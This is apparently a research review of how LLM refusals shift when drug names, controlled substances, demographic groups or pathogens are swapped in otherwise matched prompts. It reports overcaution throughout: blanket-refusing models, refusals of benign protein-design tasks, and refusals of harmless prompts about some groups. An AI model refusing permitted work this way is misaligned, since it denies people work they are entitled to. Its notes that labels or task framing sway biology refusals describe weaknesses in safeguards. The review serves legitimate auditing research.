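Adding context that might seem reassuring can increase refusals. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), researchers added a prefix invoking legal authority to *OR-Bench* prompts. Refusals rose significantly for small Llama, Apertus and Gemma models in all three languages tested, with both versions of the prefix. A model that weighed the user's purpose might have refused less. Perhaps legal vocabulary often appears near mentions of crime in the models' training text, which would again fit graded association, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

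### Brand and generic names

A drug's brand and generic names refer to the same drug, so swapping them avoids the argument over whether a synonym has changed the request. There are thousands of such pairs. But most of the research on these swaps measures whether the model answers correctly, and very little measures whether it refuses.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues started this line of work with *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (2024). They replaced generic drug names with brand names in 726 questions from two medical exam datasets, MedQA and MedMCQA, and had physicians remove any question that the swap had made inaccurate or ambiguous. Accuracy fell by about 4 percent on average, and Llama-3-70B's fell from 76.6 to 69.7 percent. Ignorance of the names probably didn't cause the drop, since the larger models matched brands to generics more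 than 97 percent of the time when asked directly.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of the questions in their original wording. In Dolma, a public collection of training text, they found overlaps with 99 percent of the MedQA test questions and 34 percent of those in MedMCQA. But accuracy fell further on MedMCQA, which is the opposite of what one would expect if memorised wording were the main problem. A model may be able to recognise a thoroughly memorised question even after one name has changed, though this is a guess.

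Other studies find that models infer a lot from the form of a drug's name. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models rely too much on names when identifying the ingredients of Chinese medicines. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested this with invented drugs. They attached made-up stems to real endings, as in "dimicillin", which has the ending of an antibiotic but doesn't exist. All ten models were more likely to treat such names as real medicines, or to choose the definition that the ending implied, than when the ending was invented, and some accepted "tablecillin".

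To measure how much a real drug's name owes to its ending, Mo and colleagues compared the model's probability of choosing the right definition for three versions of the name:

affix score = (p(invented stem, real ending) − p(both invented)) / (p(real name) − p(both invented))

A score near 1 means that the ending of a drug's name alone accounts for nearly all of the effect. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary of the results for the institute's own Olmo 3 model, reports that the model showed little sign of specific knowledge of 51 to 59 percent of the drugs and appeared to depend on the ending for another 12 to 18 percent.

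These figures concern recognition, but the same calculation would work for refusals. Suppose a model refuses a harmless question about a sedative 40 percent of the time, the same question about an invented drug with the same ending 30 percent of the time, and one about a wholly invented name 5 percent of the time. The score is 25/35, or about 0.71, so most of the extra refusals would remain when only the ending is real. The result also complicates the use of invented medicines in an audit, because an invented name with a real ending isn't as new to the model as the auditor may have intended.

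*CLINIC* (2025) counts a different kind of refusal, using invented drug names. Its prompts tell the model to decline if it doesn't know the drug, so a refusal is an admission of ignorance and a high refusal rate is a good result.

The closest thing to a refusal test with real name pairs is in *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked five models for text that treated the brand and generic versions of 50 medicines as different drugs, for example an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Since the two are the same drug, the model should decline or correct the user. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. Llama3-70B did best, declining 21. Results were similar when the researchers swapped the positions of the brand and generic names.

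GPT-4 and GPT-4o declined 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason when the prompt said that they could decline and reminded them to recall the facts first. So the models had the relevant fact but seldom used it without those instructions. Fine-tuning on such requests also made two models decline far more often. The models tested are old, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model refuses requests with one name more readily than requests with the other, because both names appear in the same request.

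A drug's brand and generic names can also differ in tone. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) recorded which name models used when recommending treatments to different people. Among responses that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, the brand name Zoloft appeared in 16.5 percent of those written for clinicians and 35.3 percent of those written for patients. Aripiprazole (Abilify) and lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) followed the same pattern. If models associate brand names with patients and generic names with professionals, a difference in refusals might come from who seems to be asking. An auditor could separate this effect from that of the name itself by stating the same user role in both versions.

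None of these studies compares refusals of the same harmless question asked under each name. Such a test would be easy to run, but the cleanest swap in medicine remains largely untried.

### Controlled substances and other products

Evidence about refusal is better for controlled substances. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked 11 models for help synthesising 282 substances, ranging from harmless compounds to banned ones, and 201 designer drugs, mostly less familiar chemical relatives of controlled drugs. Their refusal rate leaves out responses in which the model failed to identify the substance, which sensibly avoids mistaking ignorance for leniency. It also leaves out responses that revealed something relevant before refusing. The table shows part of their results at the highest reasoning setting.

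| Model | Harmless compounds refused | Substances banned in sport refused | Drugs controlled under US law refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 42% | 97% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39% | 73% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 15% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 16% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Muse Spark is a nearly pure case of blanket refusal. To stop such a model from scoring well, Wang and colleagues combine the share of harmless requests it answers (c) with the share of controlled or designer substances it refuses (q):

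A = √(c × q)

Muse Spark refuses virtually everything it should, but it scores about 23 percent because it answers only about 5 percent of the harmless requests.

GPT-5.5 scored about 85 percent on the established substances and 67 percent on the designer drugs. Since c is the same in both scores, the drop implies that it refused roughly three quarters of the established substances and roughly half of the designer drugs. These rates are lower than those in the table because the score uses only one way of writing each substance and averages over reasoning settings. Wang and colleagues think GPT-5.5 may be recognising known molecules more than assessing risk. If so, it is the clearest example so far of a model that handles familiar entities well and their unfamiliar relatives badly.

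One problem with that reading is that three of the eleven classes of designer drug (peptides, supposed cognitive enhancers and a group of drugs for erectile dysfunction) contain only compounds that aren't themselves controlled, yet a model scores higher for refusing them. GPT-5.5 refused none of the peptides at its highest setting, while Claude Fable 5 refused them all. If GPT-5.5 answered everything in those three classes and refused the other eight as often as it refused established substances, its overall refusal rate would be about 56 percent, which would account for most of the drop. The real figures for the other two classes could strengthen or weaken this explanation. Either way, an average across all eleven classes mixes substances that deserve the same treatment as controlled drugs with some that may not.

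The study also serves as an alias test because it presents each of the 282 substances under a common name and three kinds of chemical identifier. Averaged over the controlled categories, GPT-5.5's refusal rate ranged from 81 to 90 percent across these four forms, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 56 to 72 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused far less, with rates from 1 to 17 percent. No form consistently produced more refusals across models and categories of substance. A model following a principle about dangerous substances would give the same answer whatever the label. But the comparison has no paraphrase baseline, and because the researchers excluded unidentified substances, the rates for different forms may cover slightly different sets of molecules.

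Legal status probably has some effect on refusals. US law sorts controlled drugs into schedules, with the tightest restrictions on Schedule I. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 87 percent of requests about Schedule I drugs and 21 percent of those about Schedule IV. The difference could reflect a principle about how serious the harm is, but it could equally reflect how often each drug appears in warnings and news reports, because the most restricted drugs tend to be notorious.

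To separate these explanations, an audit needs two substances with the same legal status but different reputations. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) reports a pilot of this kind, built over a hackathon weekend. The pilot treats psilocybin and cannabis as belonging to the same federal schedule. In one comparison, a small model refused 33 percent of requests about growing psilocybin mushrooms and none about growing cannabis. Each cell had only three or four prompts, so 33 percent may be a single refusal, but a rerun with 27 prompts found a difference in the same direction. The two substances also aren't fully equivalent in law, since many US states allow cannabis. A model that answered cannabis requests more readily for that reason would be following the law fairly closely.

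Ordinary products have been studied even less. The literature appears to contain no matched refusal tests of, for example, two weed killers with the same toxicity but different reputations, or a legal firework and a banned one with the same charge. The results for chemicals suggest that such tests would find differences, but don't indicate how large they would be for the household questions that most users ask.

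## Swapping demographic groups

Researchers have tested refusals about demographic groups far more thoroughly than refusals about medicines or household products. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy adapted 800 request templates from a public set of mostly synthetic prompts, leaving a blank for the target group. The requests are for demeaning text, such as an essay arguing that the group shouldn't hold senior jobs. Filling the blank with 21 nationalities, 10 religions, 5 genders and 5 sexual orientations produced 32,800 prompts. They tested these on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, running Gemini with its adjustable safety filter off and on. The study appeared online in October 2025 and at the ACL language technology conference in July 2026, but the models date from 2024.

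### Which groups the models protected most

Among religions, all three models refused requests targeting Jews and Muslims most often and those targeting Taoists least often. Among nationalities, Mexicans ranked in the top three for refusals in every model, while Americans, Canadians and French people were always near the bottom. GPT-4o also often refused requests targeting Chinese people and Iranians, perhaps partly because a nationality can stand in for a government. Every model complied most readily with requests targeting heterosexuals. Llama and Gemini complied least with requests about transgender men and women, and most with requests about men and women.

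The size of these differences varied by model. Cramér's V measures how strongly the target group predicts the type of response (refusal, partial refusal or compliance). It is 0 if every group gets the same mix of responses and 1 if the group determines the response completely. With three response types and n responses, V = √(χ² / 2n), and the study's χ² statistics imply these values:

| Groups swapped | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro, filter off | Gemini 1.5 Pro, filter on |
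|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Religion | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Nationality | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

GPT-4o's result for gender was the only one that wasn't statistically significant. The article's text gives p = 0.087, but its appendix gives p = 0.209, which matches the test statistic. Either way, the result is weak evidence that GPT-4o treats genders equally, because it refused 644 of the 800 templates for all five genders, which left little room for a difference. The test was also less sensitive than a paired test would have been, because it treated the responses for each gender as separate samples even though they came from the same templates.

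GPT-4o refused only 407 of the templates for all five sexual orientations, so it refused at least 237 templates for every gender but not for every orientation. The extremity of the templates therefore can't fully explain its refusals about gender. Those refusals were also much longer, averaging 111 tokens, compared with 20 for nationality and 28 for religion. OpenAI may have trained the model more carefully on gender, but the study doesn't test this.

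Gemini's group differences were larger in all four categories with the filter on, which might mean that the filter reacts more to some groups than to others. But the number of templates Gemini refused for all 21 nationalities fell from 446 to 303 with the filter on, even though a filter should add refusals. The study may have left out some blocked responses, or something else may have changed between the two runs.

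The labels are more reliable for refusals than for compliance or partial refusals. A phrase search identified about 72 percent of all responses as refusals, and each model then labelled its own remaining responses. When compared with human labels, the method's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was about 98 percent for refusals, 54 percent for compliance and 56 percent for partial refusals.

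Khorramrouz and Levy ran the experiment only once and had no paraphrase baseline. These limitations matter less for average refusal rates than they would in a small audit, because odd reactions to single sentences tend to cancel out over 800 templates. Reactions to features of a group's name, such as its rarity, don't cancel out. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) shows why a paraphrase baseline is useful. In its audit of decisions about applications, verdicts changed with wording and position, but it found no demographic differences within the limits of its sensitivity.

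### Aliases and combined identities

Replacing "Jews" with "Jewish people" made no significant difference to the results. This is only weak evidence against exact string matching, because it comes from a single alias test.

The templates that a model refused for every group are stronger evidence against the idea that it relies on a list of groups. GPT-4o refused 430 templates for all 21 nationalities and Llama refused 292, so both often refused even when the targets were Americans or Canadians. Something other than the nationality must have led to those refusals, whether the meaning of the request or a familiar phrase. A learned principle does not easily explain the templates that models refused for some groups but not others, in a pattern too consistent to be chance.

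Khorramrouz and Levy also paired each of four nationalities (Mexican, American, Canadian and French) and two religions (Jewish and Taoist) with men, women, transgender men and transgender women. They put the resulting 24 groups into 400 of the templates, which made another 9,600 prompts.

Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of demeaning requests about Mexicans and 60 percent of those about men. If either word can trigger a refusal, the model should refuse at least 80 percent of requests about "Mexican men", and 92 percent if the triggers work independently (1 − 0.2 × 0.4). If the model has learned a principle, it should refuse at the same rate for every group, because the request is equally demeaning whoever it targets. If refusals come from graded association, the rate for "Mexican men" could fall between 60 and 80 percent, because the combination partly resembles each of its components.

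GPT-4o and Llama gave mixed results:

| Combination | Example | Typical refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups with high rates | Mexican transgender men | between the two single-group rates |
| Low-rate nationality or religion, with men | American men | close to the lower rate |
| Low-rate nationality or religion, with women | American women | close to the higher rate |
| Low-rate nationality or religion, with a transgender group | French transgender women | often well above the rate for the nationality or religion alone |
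| High-rate nationality or religion, with men or women | Jewish men | between the two rates, except for Mexican women |

The in-between rates are evidence against a list in which any one word is enough to trigger a refusal. A list of exact names could explain some drop, since "Mexican men" doesn't contain "Mexicans", but it wouldn't explain why the rate falls only partway. Graded association fits better, though it could fit almost any of these results. It could even explain why GPT-4o sometimes refused more for a combination than for the transgender group alone, if the training examples included that combination.

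When one component had a high rate and the other had a low rate, the combined rate usually didn't differ significantly from the higher one, though 400 templates are too few to reliably detect a 5-point gap.

### Equal insults and unequal harm

The models generally refused more often for groups that face more discrimination. Someone could defend this as a principle, since an insult aimed at a persecuted minority may do more damage than the same insult aimed at Canadians, and a model that weighs consequences should be stricter about it. A critic could reply that the requests were equally demeaning and that common definitions of hate speech don't rank groups by how badly society treats them. For example, the definition in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a study of hate-speech classifiers, is based on characteristics such as religion, sex and national origin, so it also covers Christians,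 men and Americans. Khorramrouz and Levy didn't measure how the severity of harm varied by group, so their data can't settle the dispute.

Research on jokes gives the harm-based reading its best support. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models for jokes told by one kind of person about another, and then reversed the roles. Their measure is the absolute difference between the two refusal rates:

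gap = |r(A jokes about B) − r(B jokes about A)|

The table shows some of the largest gaps, in percentage points. In each case, reversing the roles lowered the refusal rate.

| Joke with the higher refusal rate | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about a poor person | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied person about a physically disabled person | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
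| White person about a Black person | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Software engineer about a janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |
| Man about a woman | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |

These pairs had the largest gaps in their categories, so typical gaps are smaller. Grok's low figures may only mean that it refuses few jokes of any kind. Still, the pattern matches the familiar view that jokes are worse when they mock people with less power. It also extends to janitors, who are unlikely to appear on any list of protected groups, so the models may have learned something general about status.

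Refusal rates were also about 15 points lower when the request said that the person telling the joke was blind or a janitor than when it mentioned no teller. Kim and colleagues object that this treats some groups as inherently vulnerable and others as suspect. If mocking people with less power is worse than mocking people with more, a model should treat the two versions of a role reversal differently, and they are not an invariance pair.

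Other evidence about disability fits the harm-based reading less well. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with hateful requests designed to be hard to refuse. The share a model declined varied by up to 42 percent between groups. Protection was strongest on average for Black people and weak for disabled people in both English and Portuguese, yet hatred of disabled people does not seem less harmful. The models may have seen fewer refusals about disability in training, though the study didn't measure this. In the joke requests, mentioning an able-bodied teller may have made the difference in status more obvious.

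The reasons a model gives could help separate these explanations. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* looks at cases where a classifier misses hate aimed at one group but catches it in the same sentence about others. It records whether the classifier's explanation denies that the group was a target or treats the remark as personal. When a model complies with a request, an auditor could similarly record whether its response describes the request as harmless or doesn't mention harm at all.

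### Harmless requests about the same groups

Several studies suggest that models are more likely to refuse a harmless request when it names some demographic groups. That shouldn't happen if models were stricter about those groups only because insults to them do more harm.

Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, combined 50 sentence openings with 98 group descriptions and asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete the resulting 4,900 prompts. A typical opening says that a member of the group "is known for" something. Gemini completed every prompt, while GPT-5.2 refused 169, 104 of them about race or ethnicity. GPT-5.2 is much newer than the models in the 41-group study, though OpenAI has since replaced it with stronger models.

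The article gives GPT-5.2's refusal rates as 17.8 percent for "Black person", 11.8 percent for "Asian person" and 8.9 percent for "Jewish person". But each description had 50 openings, so its refusal rate must be a multiple of 2 percent. The figures match 30, 20 and 15 refusals as shares of the 169 total, so the actual rates were probably 60, 40 and 30 percent. Three of the 98 descriptions would then account for 65 refusals, a pattern that looks more like a short trigger list than anything in the 41-group results.

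GPT-5.2 refused none of the Swahili versions, and Zhang, Njuguna and Feng conclude that its refusals depend on English wording. The machine translations contained errors, so the English and Swahili versions weren't always equivalent, but it would be surprising if errors removed every refusal. In the race category, GPT-5.2 produced stereotypes 39.2 percent of the time in English and 51.2 percent in Swahili. Its refusals in English may explain much of this gap, because a refusal can't contain a stereotype.

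These openings may not be harmless, since GPT-5.2 completed more than 40 percent of them with a stereotype. Declining to say what a Black person "tends to" do is defensible, but a model that declined on principle would do so about as often for other groups.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models on four existing sets of prompts. On one set, ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 percent of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5 percent of those about Latinos, its two highest rates. When one user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B refused to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

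These prompts aren't swaps, because each group has its own sentences. A group can have a high overall refusal rate just because more of its prompts are toxic. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore calculate the rate each group would have if its prompts had the same toxic share as the whole dataset:

adjusted rate = r(harmless) × P(harmless) + r(toxic) × P(toxic)

In this formula, r is the refusal rate for that group's prompts of each kind, and P is the share of that kind in the whole dataset. Suppose a model refuses 10 percent of a group's harmless prompts and 60 percent of its toxic ones. If 70 percent of the group's prompts are toxic, the raw rate is 45 percent. If only half of the whole dataset is toxic, the adjusted rate is 35 percent. In the audit, the adjustment changed rates by at most 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 points for a European model called Teuken. The adjustment can't correct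 for other differences between groups' prompts, such as whether the harmless ones are more likely to mention persecution.

The audit also reports weaker protection against toxic prompts about disability. The clearest case is Airavata, a small Indian model, which gave harmful answers to 8.99 percent of prompts about mental disability. Llama-3.1-8B's rates for the groups reported ranged from 0.04 percent for Muslims to 0.20 percent for women, which is too low to show much about how its treatment of groups differs.

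Requests to clean up hateful text have a legitimate purpose even though they contain abuse. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to detoxify English posts while keeping their meaning. Refusal rates ranged from about 3 to 32 percent, depending on the model and dataset, and included responses that did the task but added moral advice. For each category of target, the researchers calculated

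R = share of the refusals / share of the dataset

R was 1.63 for nationality, so posts about nationality made up a 63 percent larger share of the refusals than of the data. R was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology, 0.99 for disability and 0.81 for gender and sex.

In one of the three datasets, only about a fifth of the refused posts contained a swear word, so profanity wasn't the main trigger there. However, the refused posts were generally more toxic than average, so the ratios may partly reflect how toxic the posts about each group were. Putting different groups into the same post would separate the effect of the group from the effect of toxicity.

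Together, these studies suggest that refusals depend more on associations with particular groups than on a principle. Jewish people, for example, are among the groups with the most refusals for both demeaning and harmless requests, although the two findings come mostly from different models. A stronger test would send the same models matched harmful and harmless requests about every group.

### Who is asking, and how the model answers

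An auditor can also swap the user's demographic group. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) sent requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B, with 30 requests for each of eight kinds of user. Each request began by describing the user as younger or older, male or female, and US-born or an immigrant. Neither model refused any of them. This is weak evidence about refusal training, because ordinary career advice is so harmless that even a biased model would probably give it. And if a model did refuse 2 percent of requests from one kind of user, a sample of 30 would miss this more than half the time.

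The researchers then looked for differences in tone. GPT-4 used 0.73 hedging words such as "might" or "could" per 100 words for younger US-born men, and 0.40 for older US-born women (p = 0.012). In answers of about 150 words, the men got one extra hedge in every two answers. Llama's answers were less positive for older immigrant women than for younger immigrant men (p = 0.047).

Neither finding is strong. Comparing all 28 pairs of identities on four measures in two models takes 224 tests, and about 11 of those would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues didn't correct for this, and they call the results exploratory.

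Refusals can depend on the user's identity when the topic is more sensitive. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) used sentence openings from BOLD, a set of mostly harmless prompts about demographic groups drawn from Wikipedia. It found 706 that a model completed for some stated identities but not for others. Within those prompts, refusal rates differed consistently between users described as Black and users described as White (z = 11.32, where about 2 is the usual threshold for significance). Random variation could produce many cases where a model refuses only some identities, but it wouldn't easily explain such a consistent difference between two groups.

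*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard training methods such as reinforcement learning improved responses overall but widened the differences in response quality between demographic groups. Rewarding the model on matched pairs of prompts narrowed those differences, and the model still adapted its answers when the demographic information was relevant.

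## Swapping pathogens and biological targets

Changing the pathogen in a request usually changes how dangerous the answer would be, so biology audits rely mostly on contrast pairs, which test whether a model refuses more often as the target becomes more dangerous. Auditors can rank targets by danger using government lists of regulated pathogens and toxins. But models have probably seen these public lists in training, so a model could sort the targets correctly from memory without weighing the danger of any request.

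### One task, three targets

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. Each group applies the same protein-design task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, to a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target. The benign target is a human protein with no biosecurity flag. The borderline target comes from an organism that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four, or that the World Health Organization classes as a priority pathogen. A target counts as dual-use (open to both beneficial and harmful use) if its organism is on the US Federal Select Agent Program's list of regulated pathogens and toxins, if its organism requires biosafety level 4, or if a protein database labels the target a toxin.

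In May 2026 the researchers sent every prompt to 19 models five times. For 18 of the models, three language models from companies outside the test judged each response, and the majority label counted. A refusal meant declining outright or steering the user to a different task. To measure how well each model separated the tiers, the researchers used Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = r(dual-use) − r(benign)

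Here r is the refusal rate. J is 1 if a model refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign one, and 0 if it refuses both equally often. J is calculated like a net shift, but a large value is good here because these are contrast pairs. J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787 for Grok 4.20, 1.000 − 0.766 = 0.234 for Claude Opus 4.7, and 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038 for Kimi K2.6.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | J |
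|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.038 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts overall, but its refusal rate barely differed between tiers, which is close to blanket refusal. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all refused every dual-use prompt, but 4.5 and 4.6 refused only a third of the benign ones. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that its predecessor had usually answered, 21 of them about benign human proteins.

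J counts partial refusals as answers. This matters most for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fully answered only 16 percent of the dual-use prompts and partially refused 64 percent. The article gives no matching figure for Gemini's responses to benign prompts, so it isn't clear whether the model hedged because of the risk or hedges about protein design in general.

### The official list as a confound

A high J doesn't show that a model has learned a principle, because the select agent list partly defines the dual-use tier. A model that had memorised the list and refused any request naming an agent on it could score well without assessing the danger.

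Weidener and colleagues print only one group of prompts in full, and it has another problem. The dual-use prompt describes its target, a bacterial toxin, as a "select agent", so a model could refuse because of those two words without recognising the toxin. The benign and dual-use prompts also differ in their verbs, in how tightly the new protein must bind and in the software they name. Small differences like these may average out over 47 groups, but the regulatory label won't if other dual-use prompts contain it too. The researchers checked that prompts in the three tiers were of similar length and that no technical keyword appeared in only one tier, but the keyword check apparently didn't cover regulatory labels.

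It isn't clear that a model should refuse the sample's dual-use prompt, since a protein that binds to a toxin might neutralise it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar request, for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, among its routine tasks because it resembles work on antivenoms. Refusing this kind of request therefore raises a model's score on the sample's benchmark but lowers it on *BioSecBench-Refusal*.

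The borderline tier partly tests whether a model relies only on the official list, because listed organisms should have gone into the dual-use tier. A model that did so would treat borderline targets much like human proteins. The Claude models refused more than 91 percent of borderline prompts and Grok 4.20 refused 54 percent, so none of them can be using that list alone. They could still be using a longer list of pathogens, or refusing whatever resembles a dangerous microbe. GPT-5.5 behaved more like a model that uses only the official list, since it refused borderline targets slightly less often than benign ones but refused dual-use targets far more often.

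A separate set of 15 prompts that any well-trained model should refuse provides better evidence against a pure list. Weidener and colleagues drew the targets from the same dual-use pool, but these prompts openly seek a harmful result and mention no medical or defensive purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96 percent of the time on these prompts and 17 percent on the ordinary dual-use prompts. For Nemotron 3 Super, the rates were 89 and 7 percent. Both models must have responded to something besides the target's name, though it may have been alarming words rather than the purpose. The comparison is rough because the researchers scored the 15 prompts with a phrase search. That may partly explain the odd result for GPT-5.4 Mini, which appeared to refuse openly harmful requests less often (11 percent) than research requests (42 percent).

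The benchmark lacks off-list equivalents, which are agents that the list omits but experts consider as dangerous as the listed ones. The table shows how they would help, assuming a task that a model should refuse for any dangerous agent.

| Target in the prompt | Memorised list | Reaction to the label | Learned principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed agent, described as a select agent | refuses | refuses | refuses |
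| Same agent, description removed | refuses | answers | refuses |
| Unlisted agent of equal danger | answers | answers | refuses |
| Harmless organism, wrongly described as a select agent | answers | refuses | answers |

The third row would be the most informative and the hardest to build. Experts would have to agree on the danger, and the auditor probably couldn't publish the pairs, because they would reveal dangerous agents that the regulations don't cover. Harmless relatives of listed agents avoid that problem. For example, the bacterium that ferments natto, a Japanese soybean dish, belongs to the same genus as the anthrax bacterium. If a model refused protein-design requests about the natto bacterium more often than the same requests about an unrelated harmless bacterium, that would be evidence of graded association.

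Existing data may allow part of the comparison. A target can enter the dual-use tier through its toxin label alone, so some of the 47 dual-use targets may not be on the select agent list. Separating these from the listed targets could help explain Grok 4.20's refusals, but not those of the Claude models, which refused everything in the tier.

### Changing the task instead of the target

*RefusalBench* covers eight kinds of task, so it can also be used to test whether the organism's name alone decides the response. If it did, refusal rates wouldn't depend on the task. The table gives the four Claude models' combined refusal rates for six of the tasks.

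| Task | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's structure | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Planning a protocol | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing analysis scripts | 27% | 35% | 100% |
| Designing a binding protein | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Designing an enzyme | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Improving a protein's stability | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For borderline targets, the Claude models refused 35 percent of scripting requests and every request of the other seven kinds, so the target's name alone didn't determine whether they refused. Weidener and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have judged writing code to be far enough from causing harm, or that its safeguards may have missed this kind of request. The 35 percent is an average across four models, and the totals for each tier imply that Opus 4.7 refused about 64 percent of the borderline scripting requests while the other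 three refused 20 to 24 percent.

The scripting row also contains the best evidence that the model follows a list. Replacing a human protein with a borderline pathogen raised refusals by only 8 points, which is within the margin of error, but replacing the borderline pathogen with a dual-use target raised them by 65 points. A memorised list or a reaction to the words "select agent" would produce that jump. A principle could too, if it set the threshold for scripts just above the borderline tier. Five scripting prompts per tier are too few to distinguish these explanations.

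The benign column involves no pathogens, yet refusals range from 10 to 100 percent. Before the test, Weidener and colleagues ranked the eight tasks by how directly someone could use the output, and refusals roughly follow that ranking. They report a rank correlation of 0.976, but their published rates give 0.88. They take the pattern as a sign that refusals depend on the task's potential for harm rather than on keywords.

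That reading is hard to accept for the benign targets. Making an ordinary human protein more stable isn't dangerous, no matter how usable the result is, so a principle about harm doesn't explain why the Claude models always refused to help with it. A list of task words could produce the same ranking. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a keyword explanation, because they didn't reword the prompts or remove particular words. Other developers' models don't share the ranking. Across all three tiers, GPT-5.5 refused 97 percent of scripting requests and 57 percent of requests about predicting structures.

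### Prompts that leave out the agent

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) uses expert judgement instead of database labels to decide what a model should refuse. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt passed three rounds of review. The specialists think models should answer 144 of the prompts and refuse the other 398 for the general public. Of those 398, 249 cover the highest-risk topics and 149 cover dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to discuss. In some prompts, the specialists deliberately hid the type of agent so that a model can't rely on a name to recognise the risk. The prompts also vary in tone, length and directness, but they aren't matched, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of changing one pathogen.

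The researchers ran each prompt ten times on 52 models. Refusal rates on the hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless prompts, but the strictest ones answered fewer. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3 percent and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7 percent.

As graded association predicts, over-refusal was concentrated near the boundary between safe and hazardous topics, in areas such as pathogen evolution and the history of biological weapons. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 23 of the 60 harmless prompts near that boundary (38 percent) and 10 of the other 84 (12 percent). Those 10 included half of the prompts about protein engineering, which fits the high refusal rates for ordinary protein design in *RefusalBench*.

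Opus 4.7 has a J of 0.234 on *RefusalBench*, but calculating J from the *BioTIER* figures gives 0.955 − 0.213 = 0.742, more than three times as high. Both groups tested the model in May 2026, and it refused nearly all the hazardous prompts in each benchmark. The gap comes from the benign prompts, which are about designing proteins in one benchmark and span biology more broadly in the other. A model's J therefore depends on which benign prompts are used.

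*BioTIER* also includes a measure of danger that doesn't follow the official list, which *RefusalBench* lacks. Marshall and colleagues tagged the 174 of 398 hazardous prompts that involve a select agent. These make up 33 percent of the highest-risk prompts and 62 percent of the less dangerous dual-use research prompts. A model that followed the list would therefore refuse more of the dual-use research prompts, while one that weighed danger as the experts do would refuse more of the highest-risk prompts.

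Marshall and colleagues don't report refusal rates by tag, or separately for the prompts that hide the agent. The closest evidence is the set of ten prompts that all 52 models consistently refused. Seven of them involve select agents, but chance alone would produce seven or more about 9 percent of the time. Six are both highest-risk and tagged, a combination that makes up only a fifth of the hazardous prompts. This hints that danger and listing both matter, but the evidence comes from very few prompts and mainly reflects the most permissive models, since the stricter ones refuse many more.

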